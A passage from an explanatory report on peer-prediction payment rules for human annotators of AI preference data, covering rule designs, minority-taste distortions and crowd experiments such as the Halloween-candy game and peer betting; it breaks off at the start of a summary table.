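Different payment rules correspond to different measures of information. The rule that subtracts agreement across tasks uses the total gap between P(x, y) and P(x)P(y). In the running example, the probability of each of the four pairs of answers differs from chance by 0.09, for a total of 0.36, which is twice the 0.18 in the earlier table. Prelec's rule and the 2005 rule are linked to Shannon's mutual information by the logarithmic scoring rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual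 outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that when a forecaster learns another person's report, this score rises on average by the mutual information.

### Why honesty still depends on other people

Suppose a rule calculates payments only from annotators' reports, and everyone else submits answers without reading. Those answers have no connection with the response in front of an annotator, so the average payment for any given answer is the same whatever the annotator saw. Reading costs the annotator 20 cents and can't increase their average pay, so no such rule can make careful, honest work a dominant strategy. A gold question avoids the problem because its answer doesn't depend on whether other annotators worked.

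Under most of these rules, whether honesty pays best depends on how other annotators report, even if reading the answers takes no effort. Suppose an annotator's partner always reports the opposite of what the partner thinks. Under the rule that subtracts agreement on different comparisons from agreement on the same one, an honest annotator would score −0.18, because they would match the partner 32% of the time on the same comparison and 50% on different ones. They would score 0.18 if they reversed their own answers.

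Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, proposes a rule that avoids this second failure. For a choice between left and right, two annotators need only four comparisons in common, which the developer divides into two batches. For each batch, it calculates

(both left × both right) − (left, right × right, left)

where each phrase stands for the number of comparisons with that pair of answers. It then multiplies the two batch scores. Constant answers give zero, because at least one number in each product is zero. If one annotator consistently reverses their answers, both batch scores change sign and their product stays the same, so the other annotator has no reason to copy the reversal.

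Kong calls the rule dominantly truthful, but in a restricted sense. The tasks must look alike in advance, and annotators must use the same strategy on all of them and not communicate. Honest answers may pay the same as reversing every answer. The result also leaves out the effort of answering, and Kong accepts that no rule can make someone work if nobody else does.

In the running example, the product averages 0.0324 when both annotators read carefully. Reading four comparisons takes 80 cents' worth of effort, so the developer would have to pay more than $24.69 per point.

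### What the reports mean

In the last row of the earlier table, two annotators read carefully, report the opposite of what they think, and earn as much as honest annotators. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that no payment rule can always prevent this if the developer doesn't know which patterns of answers to expect.

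Honest and dishonest annotators can submit the same reports. If annotators report errors in 20% of responses, they may have found errors in 20% and reported honestly, or found errors in 80% and reversed every answer. The developer sees the same reports in both cases and must pay the same amounts. If it paid honest annotators more than those who reversed their answers when the error rate was 20%, it would pay the reversers more when the rate was 80%.

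A developer who knows that errors are rare can tell honest answers from reversed ones, because reversed answers would make errors look common. Knowing the error rate wouldn't help with comparisons, since the better response is equally likely to be on either side, but a few gold questions, whose answers are already known, would. Annotators also have little reason to reverse their answers, because doing so requires close coordination and pays no more than honesty.

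A shared misunderstanding is more plausible because it needs no coordination. If annotators all take "better" to mean "more polite", their reports can be just as informative about one another, so peer payments will reward them just as well. Since the payments won't reveal the mistake, the developer has to explain what it means by "better" and check that annotators have understood.

Annotators may also shift the threshold between two answers. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies people who form a finely graded impression but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose a developer asks for "high" only when a response is slightly better than average. Someone whose impression is just above that threshold will expect most others to fall below it, so under output agreement they should report "low". Once these borderline annotators switch, the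 threshold has risen, and those just above the new one have the same reason to switch. In the paper's model with a bell-shaped distribution of impressions, this continues until everyone reports "low".

In the same model, the rule that subtracts agreement across tasks has a stable line between "low" and "high", but the developer can't choose where it falls. Annotators drift towards calling half the responses "high", even if the developer wanted to reserve that label for the best tenth. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, using Correlated Agreement to set the payment, and then converting the report to two labels. In their model, this gives the developer more lines to choose from.

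A fixed line at the midpoint is less of a problem when annotators compare two responses. If the developer shuffles the order, each position should win half the time, so annotators settle on the line the developer wants.

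## Do peer payments work for comparing two AI responses?

Comparisons of AI responses are often linked, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Peer payments based on patterns across many tasks generally assume that the tasks have no such links. Two newer payment rules suit comparisons and rankings better. Both make honesty an equilibrium if annotators see noisy versions of one shared quality ranking. But if annotators have different tastes, both can pay a minority to report what the majority likes.

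### Why links between comparisons matter

The rule that subtracts agreement on different comparisons works when honest answers to unrelated comparisons match only by chance. But suppose a developer tests a new response A against three older ones, B, C and D, and always shows A on the left. If A is clearly the best, two careful annotators will answer "left" every time. They match as often on different comparisons as on the same one, so they score zero, the same as if neither had read anything.

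Shuffling the order of each pair would fix this example, since answers to different comparisons would again match half the time. But the general proofs for such rules hold only if answers to different tasks are independent and follow the same distribution. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) concludes that the earlier rules don't apply to comparisons. Those rules also require two annotators to judge the same pair, so a developer who buys one label per pair has no second answer to compare.

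*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) had already extended the Correlated Agreement rule to tasks with different patterns of answers, such as questions about different places in a city. The extension helps if most people answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another, but it wasn't designed for comparisons that share a response.

### A bonus and a penalty

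The bonus-penalty payment of Chen and colleagues uses the links by bringing in a third response. Three annotators each do one comparison:

- Annotator 1 compares A with B.
- Annotator 2 compares C with B.
- Annotator 3 compares C with A.

Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be their answers, each written as +1 for the first response named and −1 for the second. Annotator 1's payment, in points, is

s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

The first term is a bonus for giving the same answer as annotator 2, and the second is a penalty for giving the same answer as annotator 3.

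| Annotator 2 prefers | Annotator 3 prefers | What this implies | Pay for choosing A | Pay for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | A, then C, then B | 2 | −2 |
| B to C | C to A | B, then C, then A | −2 | 2 |
| C to B | C to A | C is best | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | A to C | C is worst | 0 | 0 |

Annotator 1 gains or loses points only if the other two answers rank C between A and B. Annotator 1 then earns 2 points for a choice that completes a consistent ranking and loses 2 for one that creates a cycle, such as A over C, C over B and B over A.

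Honesty pays because preferring A to B is evidence both that A is good and that B is poor, so annotator 1 should expect C to do better against B than against A. Suppose careful annotators order the best and worst of the three responses correctly 90% of the time, and each closer pair 75% of the time. Their average accuracy is then 80%, as in the running example. Before reading, annotator 1 has no reason to expect C to win or lose. After preferring A to B, annotator 1 should expect annotator 2, who compares C with B, to choose C about 59% of the time, and annotator 3, who compares C with A, to choose it about 41% of the time.

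Choosing A then earns 0.37 points on average, while choosing B loses 0.37 and clicking at random averages zero. A point must be worth about 55 cents to cover 20 cents' worth of reading, so each 2-point gain or loss would be about $1.09. Adding 2 points to every payment would keep anyone from owing money.

If no annotator reads the responses, each earns zero on average. Chen and colleagues prove that when all annotators use the same strategy, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, although they would earn the same if they all reversed every answer. Annotators might earn more by coordinating on different strategies, but the researchers think such complex coordination is unlikely to arise naturally.

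They also prove that this formula is essentially the only one that works from three such answers. If another payment makes honesty strictly best whenever annotator 2 is more likely than annotator 3 to match annotator 1, it must be this formula rescaled, plus an amount that annotator 1 can't affect.

### What the bonus-penalty payment requires

The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people choose A over C more than half the time, and C over B more than half the time, they choose A over B more often than they choose A over C or C over B. The usual reward model has this property. If A scores one point more than C, and C one point more than B, the model predicts that A will beat C 73% of the time, C will beat B 73% of the time, and A will beat B 88% of the time.

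Lying can pay more than honesty even when people order every pair correctly more than half the time. In an example from Chen and colleagues, people order neighbouring items correctly 90% of the time, but the best and worst items only 60% of the time. If annotator 1 is honest, they would match annotator 2 about 45% of the time and annotator 3 about 55% of the time, so they would earn more by lying. Something similar could happen with AI responses if people can easily compare two drafts that differ in one detail but struggle with two that differ in many.

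For each pair of responses, the developer also needs other annotators to compare both with the same third response. Chen and colleagues show how to add the missing comparisons to any list, making it at most six times as long. At 50 cents per comparison, a job of 10,000 comparisons could then cost up to $30,000 instead of $5,000. The extra comparisons also provide training data, and a developer may need few of them if it already collects many comparisons among several responses to each prompt.

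The proof leaves out effort, although the researchers suggest that it could cover a simple choice between working and not working. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan set out to model effort and truthfulness together. They propose a rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, intended to exclude uninformed equilibria, support honest ones and reward effort. The *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, held at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, listed the work as a poster. At that stage the three researchers only hoped to prove that their rule had these properties, and no later version with the proofs seems to have appeared.

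### Paying for agreement between rankings

An annotator who reads several responses to one prompt can rank them all. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, propose paying for each pair of responses that two annotators put in the same order. The rule uses Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings order differently. With M responses and a distance of d, an annotator's score against another is

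M(M − 1)/2 − 2d

If one annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 4. An annotator's total is the sum of their scores against all the other annotators.

This is output agreement applied to pairs. In the earlier error-checking example, output agreement failed because annotators who found an error expected most others to miss it. When annotators compare responses they have never seen before, neither response is the expected winner, so if one annotator thinks A is better, another is more likely than not to agree.

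The proof assumes that no response is expected to be better than another before anyone reads them. It also assumes what Chen and colleagues call stochastic order consistency. This means that if response A is better than response B, an annotator must be more likely to form a better impression of A and a worse one of B than to form the same two impressions the other way round, whatever they think of the other responses. Annotators can differ in accuracy, but the condition can fail if their errors are too often extreme, even when strong stochastic transitivity holds.

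Under these conditions, honesty is an equilibrium and also stochastically dominant, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payment level. The proof turns any false ranking into the honest one by swapping neighbours. Suppose an annotator believes the order is A, B, C but considers reporting C, B, A. Three swaps correct the report:

1. C, B, A becomes B, C, A.
2. B, C, A becomes B, A, C.
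3. B, A, C becomes A, B, C.

Each swap reorders only one pair, bringing it into line with the annotator's view. Honest peers are more likely to share that view than to oppose it, so a swap never lowers the annotator's chance of reaching any given payment level.

The guarantee covers only one person deviating while the others stay honest. If everyone submits the same fixed ranking, they all get the maximum score. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each annotator, so that nobody can refer to a response by its position. None of the remaining strategies pays more than honesty, but this result does not cover strategies based on other visible features, such as length. Annotators who all rank by length would still agree perfectly.

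A developer can ask every annotator to name the best of ten responses. This fixes the number of winners, so the rule also avoids the shifting line between "low" and "high" described in the previous section. Two annotators each score 9 if they name the same response and −1 if they name different ones. A random choice therefore scores zero on average, and the same guarantee of honesty applies.

Annotators don't all have to rank the same responses, but at least two people must judge each pair. When they rank different subsets, the developer scores each person against one randomly chosen peer, on the pairs they share. Adding up scores from several peers could break the guarantee about payment levels, because an honest report might be more likely than another report to get the lowest total. The bonus-penalty payment doesn't need two people to judge the same pair.

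### Tests on sushi rankings

Both papers test their rules on a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The researchers treated the recorded rankings as honest and calculated what people would have earned.

Chen and colleagues first tested the bonus-penalty payment on 249 women aged 30 to 49 who came from similar regions and had taken more than 300 seconds to rank the sushi. They chose this group to reduce differences in taste. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other women at random, calculated her payment, and averaged it over 100 such draws.

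| Group | Average payment | Share with a positive average |
|---|---|---|
| 249 selected women | 0.137 points | 76.3% |
| All 5,000 people | 0.138 points | 78.5% |

When the researchers replaced the selected women's answers with random ones, only about half of the women had a positive average. The rule therefore distinguished recorded preferences from random answers, even though strong transitivity held for only 69% of the sets of three items in the selected group, compared with about 77% in the full data.

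About a fifth of the 5,000 people still earned nothing or lost points on average. Some may have had unusual tastes, but much of this could be bad luck. With 100 draws, chance would typically move a person's average by about 0.14 points, as much as the average payment. An annotator paid for 100 real comparisons would face a similar risk.

For the Kendall tau payment, Chen and colleagues ran 600 trials, each with 25 of the recorded rankings. They compared each person's recorded ranking with several replacements, including a random ranking, a partly shuffled version and a complete reversal. The recorded rankings generally earned more, but not at every payment level, so the data didn't fully support the stronger guarantee. Average pay fell as the researchers made more random swaps in a person's ranking.

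These tests replay recorded preferences without paying anyone, so they can't show whether either rule would make people work harder or answer more honestly. They also leave out the most tempting lie, reporting the popular order. Under the Kendall tau rule, the majority's answer on each pair always earns the most on average. Someone with unusual taste who already knew which kinds of sushi were popular could therefore earn more by listing them in that order than by answering honestly.

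### When 70% prefer short answers

Popular tastes would matter less if careful annotators all ranked responses in the same order, apart from errors. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for judging AI responses, but not for polarised questions such as political opinions. In their example of ranking phone features, early adopters care about innovation, while late adopters care about price and stability. An early adopter whose pay depends on two late adopters' answers may have a reason to lie.

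Differences in taste also affect ordinary judgments of AI responses. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while annotators in two other preference datasets disliked them. This may partly reflect the different settings. Stronger evidence comes from another dataset, where giving each annotator their own weights for subjective features made their choices easier to predict. Some people's own preferences are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons three days later. When their first preference had been slight, they chose the same response only 58.6% of the time.

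People easily notice a response's length and often care about it. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured. Responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average. That average doesn't show whether everyone liked longer responses or whether a large group liked them and a smaller group didn't.

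Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and they all know this. Three responses to a prompt are equally accurate, but one is short, one medium and one long. People who like short answers rank them short, medium, long, and the others rank them in reverse.

An annotator who prefers long answers has to compare the long response with the short one or, under the Kendall tau rule, rank all three responses. The other annotators are honest. The table shows the annotator's average pay for reporting honestly and for reporting the majority's taste instead.

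| Payment rule | Honest report | Majority's taste |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for matching another annotator | 30 cents | 70 cents |
| Agreement on the same comparison minus agreement on different ones, in shuffled order | −0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Bonus-penalty payment, with the medium response as the third | −0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Kendall tau payment against one other annotator | −1.2 points | 1.2 points |

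The annotator has read carefully and has a clear preference, but all four rules pay more for lying. The incentive to lie also grows as more of the minority lie. If everyone else who prefers long answers reports "short", an annotator who honestly reports "long" will never match anyone.

A reward model trained on honest labels would learn that short answers beat long ones 70% of the time, a gap of 0.85 points. If every rater who prefers long answers lies, the developer sees unanimous support for short ones and may take it as a sign of excellent data.

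*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that RLHF-style training also assumes a single reward function, although people's preferences vary. But payment for agreement can lose more information than that assumption does, because it can remove the 30%'s preferences from the data before training begins, whereas a reward model fitted to honest labels still reflects them. If the developer later wanted to train a separate model for people who like long answers, it would then have no record of what they preferred.

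Scoring agreement differently wouldn't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues prove that if their order-consistency condition fails, there are cases in which no fixed rule in a broad class makes honesty an equilibrium. The class includes rules that score each report only against a peer's report, treat all responses alike and reward the correct order when the peer is perfectly informed.

The peer truth serum is outside this class because it adjusts payments to how common each answer is. If it pays 30 cents divided by the answer's usual share, a match on "long" earns $1 and a match on "short" earns about 43 cents. Either answer then earns 30 cents on average, so the minority gains nothing by lying. But if everyone believes the split is the same for every prompt, nobody has a financial reason to read the responses.

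A shared order could be more plausible if annotators are asked a narrower question. For example, annotators who disagree about length may still agree about which response contains more factual errors. A shared order is also plausible for annotators who, in Coyne's terms, extend the designers' judgment. But if a developer wants to know what people themselves prefer, removing their disagreement would also remove the information it wants.

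### Matching people with similar tastes

The developer could instead compare annotators only with others who share their taste. In the example, an annotator who prefers long answers would then always match an honest partner by reporting honestly, and would have no reason to report "short".

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of this idea that groups people by their patterns of answers and adapts the Correlated Agreement rule to the groups. The grouping is imperfect, so the method guarantees only that people can't gain much by misreporting. The researchers found that this possible gain was reasonably small on real data, even with few groups.

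Peer payments are hard to use for preference data because the developer has to learn people's tastes from the same reports that the payment is meant to make honest. An annotator who expects to earn more in the majority group can answer like its members from the start. The developer can also mistake carelessness for a taste. If several people always click on the longer response without reading, the developer may put them in a group that prefers long answers and pay them for agreeing with one another.

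The number of groups can also grow quickly. If annotators divide two ways on each of length, tone, caution and humour, there are 16 possible groups. A team of 40 would average 2.5 people per group, but the bonus-penalty payment needs at least three.

Chen and colleagues offer another version for people in a social network. It pays someone for giving the same answer as a friend and penalises them for matching someone who isn't a friend. They tested it on records of whether 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm listened to a given artist. For Lady Gaga, 76% of users would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. For the Beatles, whose listeners were less concentrated among friends, the figure was 68.5%.

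The developer needs to know who is friends with whom, though it doesn't have to classify anyone's taste. On an annotation platform, friends may find it easiest to agree on their answers in advance.

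## What did experiments with paid crowds find?

Researchers have tried only a few peer payments on real people, and the results are mixed. In the best-known experiment, people were less honest under a peer payment than under flat pay, but honesty took no effort in that game. When people had to work for an answer, a simpler peer payment led more of them to do the work, though a bet on the correct answer led even more to do it. In many other studies, researchers told people that honesty would earn them the most but didn't explain how, so those studies mainly tested whether people believed this.

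### A game about Halloween candy

*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), was the first controlled experiment on peer prediction. In it, 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played a game about children collecting candy from a house. There are two equally common kinds of house. One has 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other has 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each child privately receives one piece without knowing which kind of house it is. A clown then asks the children what they received and pays each of them based on what they all claim.

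The researchers told players that they could claim either type of candy and that the clown couldn't check. Players had to pass a quiz about the game, and 79% of those who took it passed. Under the peer payments, they played 20 or 30 rounds with the same two or three people. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus their average payment per round.

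The first version had three players. Each player's payment depended on their own claim and the claim of one other player, whom the computer chose at random.

| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | 10 cents |
| Player claims gummy bears | 30 cents | $1.20 |

If the other players are honest, a player with M&M's can expect to earn 92 cents for telling the truth and 67 cents for lying. A player with gummy bears can expect 90 cents for the truth and 57 cents for a lie. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays each player an average of about 91 cents a round.

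But if everyone always claims M&M's, they each earn $1.50, and a single player who does this can lead the others to follow. Suppose one player claims M&M's every time and another is honest. If the third player has gummy bears, they can expect to earn $1.04 by claiming M&M's and only 60 cents by telling the truth.

Many players found the better-paid strategy without discussing it. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's regardless of their candy rose from 8% to about 46%. Players earned an average of $1.13 a round, so the buyer would have paid 24% more than for honest reports and learned much less.

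Gao and colleagues then tried a second, third and fourth set of payments. The second paid the same for matching on either candy, to make it harder for players to settle on one. The third and fourth used groups of four and based each player's payment on the other three players' claims. In the third, if everyone made the same claim, any one of them could earn more by switching. In the fourth, identical claims paid very little. The table shows how often players ended up making fixed claims, which didn't depend on their candy.

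| Version | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in fixed claims | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching on M&M's pays most | 91 cents | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% | About 5% |
| 2. Either match pays the same | 98 cents | $1.50 | 36% | Under 4% |
| 3. Identical claims are unstable | 90 cents | 80 cents | Under 5% | None |
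| 4. Identical claims pay little | 50 cents | 15 cents | Under 2% | None |

In the second version, players settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The third and fourth versions mostly stopped players from settling on one claim, but didn't make them honest. In the third, more than half the players chose their claims almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payments rewarded.

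In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15% to 20% in the first, third and fourth versions.

### Why flat pay did so well

The candy game shows that people who understand a peer payment can learn to exploit it without communicating, and that removing the obvious way to cheat doesn't necessarily make them honest. It is much weaker evidence that flat pay is better for annotation.

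The main reason is that players saw their candy on the screen, so honesty took no more effort than lying. An annotator has to read two responses to find out which is better, and flat pay doesn't reward that effort. Gao and colleagues make the same point and suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where telling the truth takes much more effort than acting strategically.

Players also had unusually good conditions for coordinating. They stayed in the same small group for the whole game and could see what the others had reported. If an annotation platform changed partners for every task and kept reports private, annotators would have less information about how others report. Gao and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with new partners in each round.

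The flat-pay group also differed in that its members played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Some of their extra honesty may have come from not seeing other people lie. A flat-pay group that could see others' claims would have separated this effect from the effect of pay.

Finally, the experiment tested an older type of rule that scores one task at a time. The later rule, which subtracts agreement on different tasks, would have paid nothing on average to players who all claimed M&M's every time, removing the reward that attracted players in the first version. But the fourth version of the game also made identical claims unprofitable and its players still didn't become honest, so a better formula may not help if people can't see why honesty pays.

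### Betting on what other people will say

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested a rule that is easier to explain. Everyone answers the same yes-or-no question, and the organiser announces what share of people it expects to say yes. Anyone who answers yes then earns

(actual share who say yes − expected share) × stake

and anyone who answers no earns the same amount with the opposite sign. A "yes" is thus a bet that the answer will be more common than expected.

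In the earlier error-checking example, a careful reader finds an error in 20% of responses. A reader who finds one expects 40% of others to find it too, so reporting it earns 20% of the stake on average. A reader who finds nothing expects only 15% of others to report an error, so saying "no error" earns 5% of the stake. Reading earns 8% of the stake on average, while guessing earns nothing. The stake has to exceed $2.50 to cover 20 cents' worth of reading.

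Unlike a bonus for matching, this rule doesn't encourage people who spot the error to hide it. They expect most others to miss it, but they also expect more people than usual to report it. The organiser has to know what share of people usually report an error, and everyone has to accept that share as a reasonable starting point.

For the first experiment, researchers recruited 210 students through Prolific. In each of ten rounds, a student saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls and had to pick the "actual" box, which the researchers had chosen by a coin flip. Students knew roughly how the colours were divided between the boxes. They could draw one ball from the actual box as a clue, but only after counting the zeros in a grid of digits.

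The researchers could therefore see who worked to get information and who guessed. The table shows how often students counted, as estimated by the paper's statistical model.

| Payment | Counted the zeros |
|---|---|
| Flat £3.25 | 72% |
| Base pay plus a bet on what others would pick | 88% |
| Base pay plus 20p for the right box, or minus 20p for the wrong one | 94% |

Peer betting increased the share who did the work by 16 percentage points, or 14 after the researchers adjusted for students' characteristics. Betting on the correct box increased that share by 23 points.

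In the paper's example, drawing a ball is worth about 8p under either kind of bet. Under the peer bet, though, this holds only if other people also draw a ball, and the value falls to about 7p if 12% of them guess instead. The difference is small, but students may also have trusted the correct answer more than they trusted one another.

Baillon and colleagues explained the bet in full, with a worked example, but did not say that honesty was the best strategy. All but four of the 210 students later answered a question about their payment correctly, but the question was too easy to show that they had worked out the best strategy.

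Students who drew a ball usually picked the box it indicated, even under flat pay. Peer betting made them work harder, but there was little dishonesty to correct. Most people on flat pay in the candy game were also honest about something they already knew. Getting annotators with no stake in the finished model to read the material may be a bigger problem than getting them to be honest.

The result is encouraging, but 72% of the students did the counting without any financial reason to. The experiment took about nine minutes. Annotators who do the same work for weeks may be less willing to put in unpaid effort, and would have more time to find ways to game a bet.

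### Admitting to breaking Covid guidance

The second experiment by Baillon and colleagues asked about information that nobody could check. In late 2020, 642 students in the UK said whether each of eight situations that went against Covid guidance, such as sharing a lift with someone, had applied to them in the past week. One group received flat pay. Another received flat pay and saw how people had answered the previous week. A third saw the same figures and used them as the expected shares in a peer bet.

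Students in the betting group admitted to more when the statements said that something had happened at least once. They answered "true" about 43% of the time in the first week, compared with 32% under flat pay, and 41% in the second week, compared with 33%. Showing students the previous week's answers without a bet had no clear effect, so seeing those answers alone doesn't explain the difference.

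The effect disappeared when the statements were about something happening at least twice. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to excuse a repeated breach, so the discomfort of admitting it may have outweighed the incentive from the bet. The betting group took longer to answer in the first week but not clearly longer in the second, so the bet may have made people more willing to admit things without making them think harder.

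The first week's result has another possible explanation. The expected shares came from a survey with flat pay, so if a student thought the bets would lead other people to admit more, "true" was a good bet whatever the student remembered. This concern is weaker for the second week, when the expected shares came from the first week's bettors and admissions were still higher. But the researchers didn't know how the students had really behaved, so they couldn't confirm that the extra admissions were true.

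Even this simple rule has drawbacks. Lehmann notes that people in the betting group felt they understood the survey less well. Lehmann also reports that a similar payment made no difference to honesty in an experiment by Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025, *Follow the money, not the majority*). He says more research is needed to explain why the two results differ.

### Predicting skilled forecasters

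Another way to strengthen peer payments is to compare people with a better-informed group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Someone who expects the other team to be well informed should do best by working out the right answer.

Using a team instead of a single peer also reduces the temptation to hide unusual information. Suppose a forecaster finds an obscure article that any other person has a 10% chance of finding. A single peer would probably miss it, so relying on it could cost the forecaster money. A team of 50 people who share what they find has only about a 0.5% chance of missing it.

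The researchers tested a variation of this idea on 1,284 people from Prolific, who each made ten forecasts. Lehmann describes three groups: one had no financial reason to be accurate, one earned more if its forecasts matched the real outcomes, and one earned more for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The researchers used examples to explain the general idea of each payment but did not give the exact formula.

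People who had to predict the superforecasters' forecasts were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. They were slightly less accurate than people whose pay depended on real outcomes, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Those two groups also spent about the same time on the questions and consulted about the same number of sources.

However, Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting experts rather than one another. They may have assumed the experts were usually right, which would give them a good reason to look for the truth. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether ordinary participants can keep each other honest. Experienced forecasters might also be better at colluding.

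In a second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect Covid deaths. The teams' median estimates were fairly similar. That doesn't prove the estimates were accurate, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy.

A developer could use the first experiment's design by having experts label a random sample of comparisons and paying annotators for matching the experts' labels. Annotators couldn't raise their pay by agreeing on an answer, because that wouldn't change the experts' labels. But this would work more like a hidden gold question than a peer payment, and it would take up experts' time. As described earlier, expert answers are also a poor check on close comparisons.

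### Small gains in ordinary settings

The peer truth serum pays people more for matching someone else's answer when that answer is rare. Radanovic and others used a modified version in 2016 for students grading one another's work in a real class. Timko and others used it in 2023 to collect information that online workers reported about themselves. According to Lehmann, both studies found small but statistically significant improvements in data quality.

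Both research teams explained only the rule's basic features. They checked whether participants had understood the explanation, but Lehmann finds it unclear whether participants understood the rule itself. The improvement may have come from the rule's formula, or simply from participants knowing that someone would compare their answers with other people's.

*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets, where people trade on what they think will happen. The two performed about equally well on its public opinion-poll platform. The result supports using peer prediction for questions that a market can't settle, but it doesn't show that either method is better than flat pay.

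### Telling people that honesty pays

The Bayesian Truth Serum is so hard to explain that its inventor, Prelec, suggested researchers skip the explanation and tell people they would earn the most by being honest. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that researchers have tested it much more thoroughly than any of the payment rules.

Paying people for honesty often works. Lehmann describes five experiments that Weaver and Prelec reported in 2013. Most of them asked people which names and terms they recognised, and some of the names were made up. People who were told that honesty would pay claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up names. When the researchers also paid people for every name they claimed to recognise, people exaggerated, but telling them that honesty would pay removed almost all of that exaggeration.

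One of those experiments asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. People who didn't have to pay said 77%, while those who made real donations gave 44%. When people were assured that honest answers would earn them more, the hypothetical figure was 47%, which eliminated about nine-tenths of the exaggeration.

Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect in 2010, when they asked students to vote on whether to donate to a public good. In a hypothetical vote, 81% supported the donation, compared with 40% when the money was real. The assurance reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%, closing just over a third of the gap. Warning students that people tend to exaggerate in hypothetical votes worked equally well. The assurance affected only women and people without experience of such studies.

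In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen asked ordinary people to judge the quality of online content. People who were told that honest answers would earn them more were more accurate than people paid by a proper scoring rule. This would be surprising if people responded only to the financial incentives, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty whatever anyone else does.

In 2017, Frank and others asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. Participants exaggerated less if they had read that researchers at MIT had helped develop an "algorithm for detecting truth telling" and that the top third of scorers would receive a 50-cent bonus. Showing them their scores as they went along made little further difference.

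The coin flips show why such studies don't test the payment rule. The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards an answer for the information it carries about other people's answers, but one person's coin flip gives no information about anyone else's. The rule therefore couldn't reward an honest report of a flip over a false one. People changed their behaviour because of what they had read, and would presumably have done the same if the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

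Researchers would need four groups to test the rule and the assurance separately. Two groups would be told that honesty pays and two wouldn't. In each pair, one group would be paid under the rule and the other would receive flat pay. If the assurance worked equally well with flat pay, the complicated rule would be unnecessary.

Weaver and Prelec came closer to testing the rule in their third experiment. They showed people a score after each answer, without telling them that honesty paid. As the survey went on, people claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. This suggests that people can learn from experience what a rule rewards, even if they couldn't follow the formula. The danger is that they may learn to lie, as players of the candy game did.

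The assurance doesn't always change people's answers. Lehmann cites a 2022 survey in which it didn't affect what people said about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. In a study of philosophical opinions, it changed the answers to four of seven questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

### When the assurance is false

Under a peer payment, honesty pays best only if other people are honest and the payment rule's assumptions hold, which no researcher can guarantee in advance. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that even then, people who all swap their answers in the same way can sometimes earn as much as honest people do.

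Lehmann gives two examples of researchers who relied on the Bayesian Truth Serum when its conditions probably didn't hold. In one, from 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices, and told some of them that the payment rewarded truthful answers. The researchers also asked how many of the colleagues who had used these practices would admit it. They evidently expected some people to lie, but the proof that honesty pays best assumes that nobody does.

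The second example is a 2019 survey of experts on future energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by at least 51%, received high scores, while those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% received a negative score. An expert who believed the middle prediction would have scored higher by choosing either of the others.

The same problem could affect AI preference data. In the earlier example where most annotators prefer short answers, someone who prefers long ones would earn more from a matching bonus by lying. If the developer told that person that honesty would earn them the most, the claim would be false.

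A false assurance is also likely to work less well over time, because an annotator who does hundreds of comparisons can see which answers earn more. Someone filling in a single survey has little chance to notice this. Lehmann warns that people who find out may stop trusting researchers' instructions, and that the ethics of this method have received too little attention.

### How the payments compare

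The table compares the main experiments that gave people at least a general explanation of the payment. The last column shows how each payment performed against flat pay or, for the forecasts, against no incentive for accuracy.

| Task | Payment | Could researchers check the truth? | Did finding it take effort? | How well did people understand the payment? | Result |
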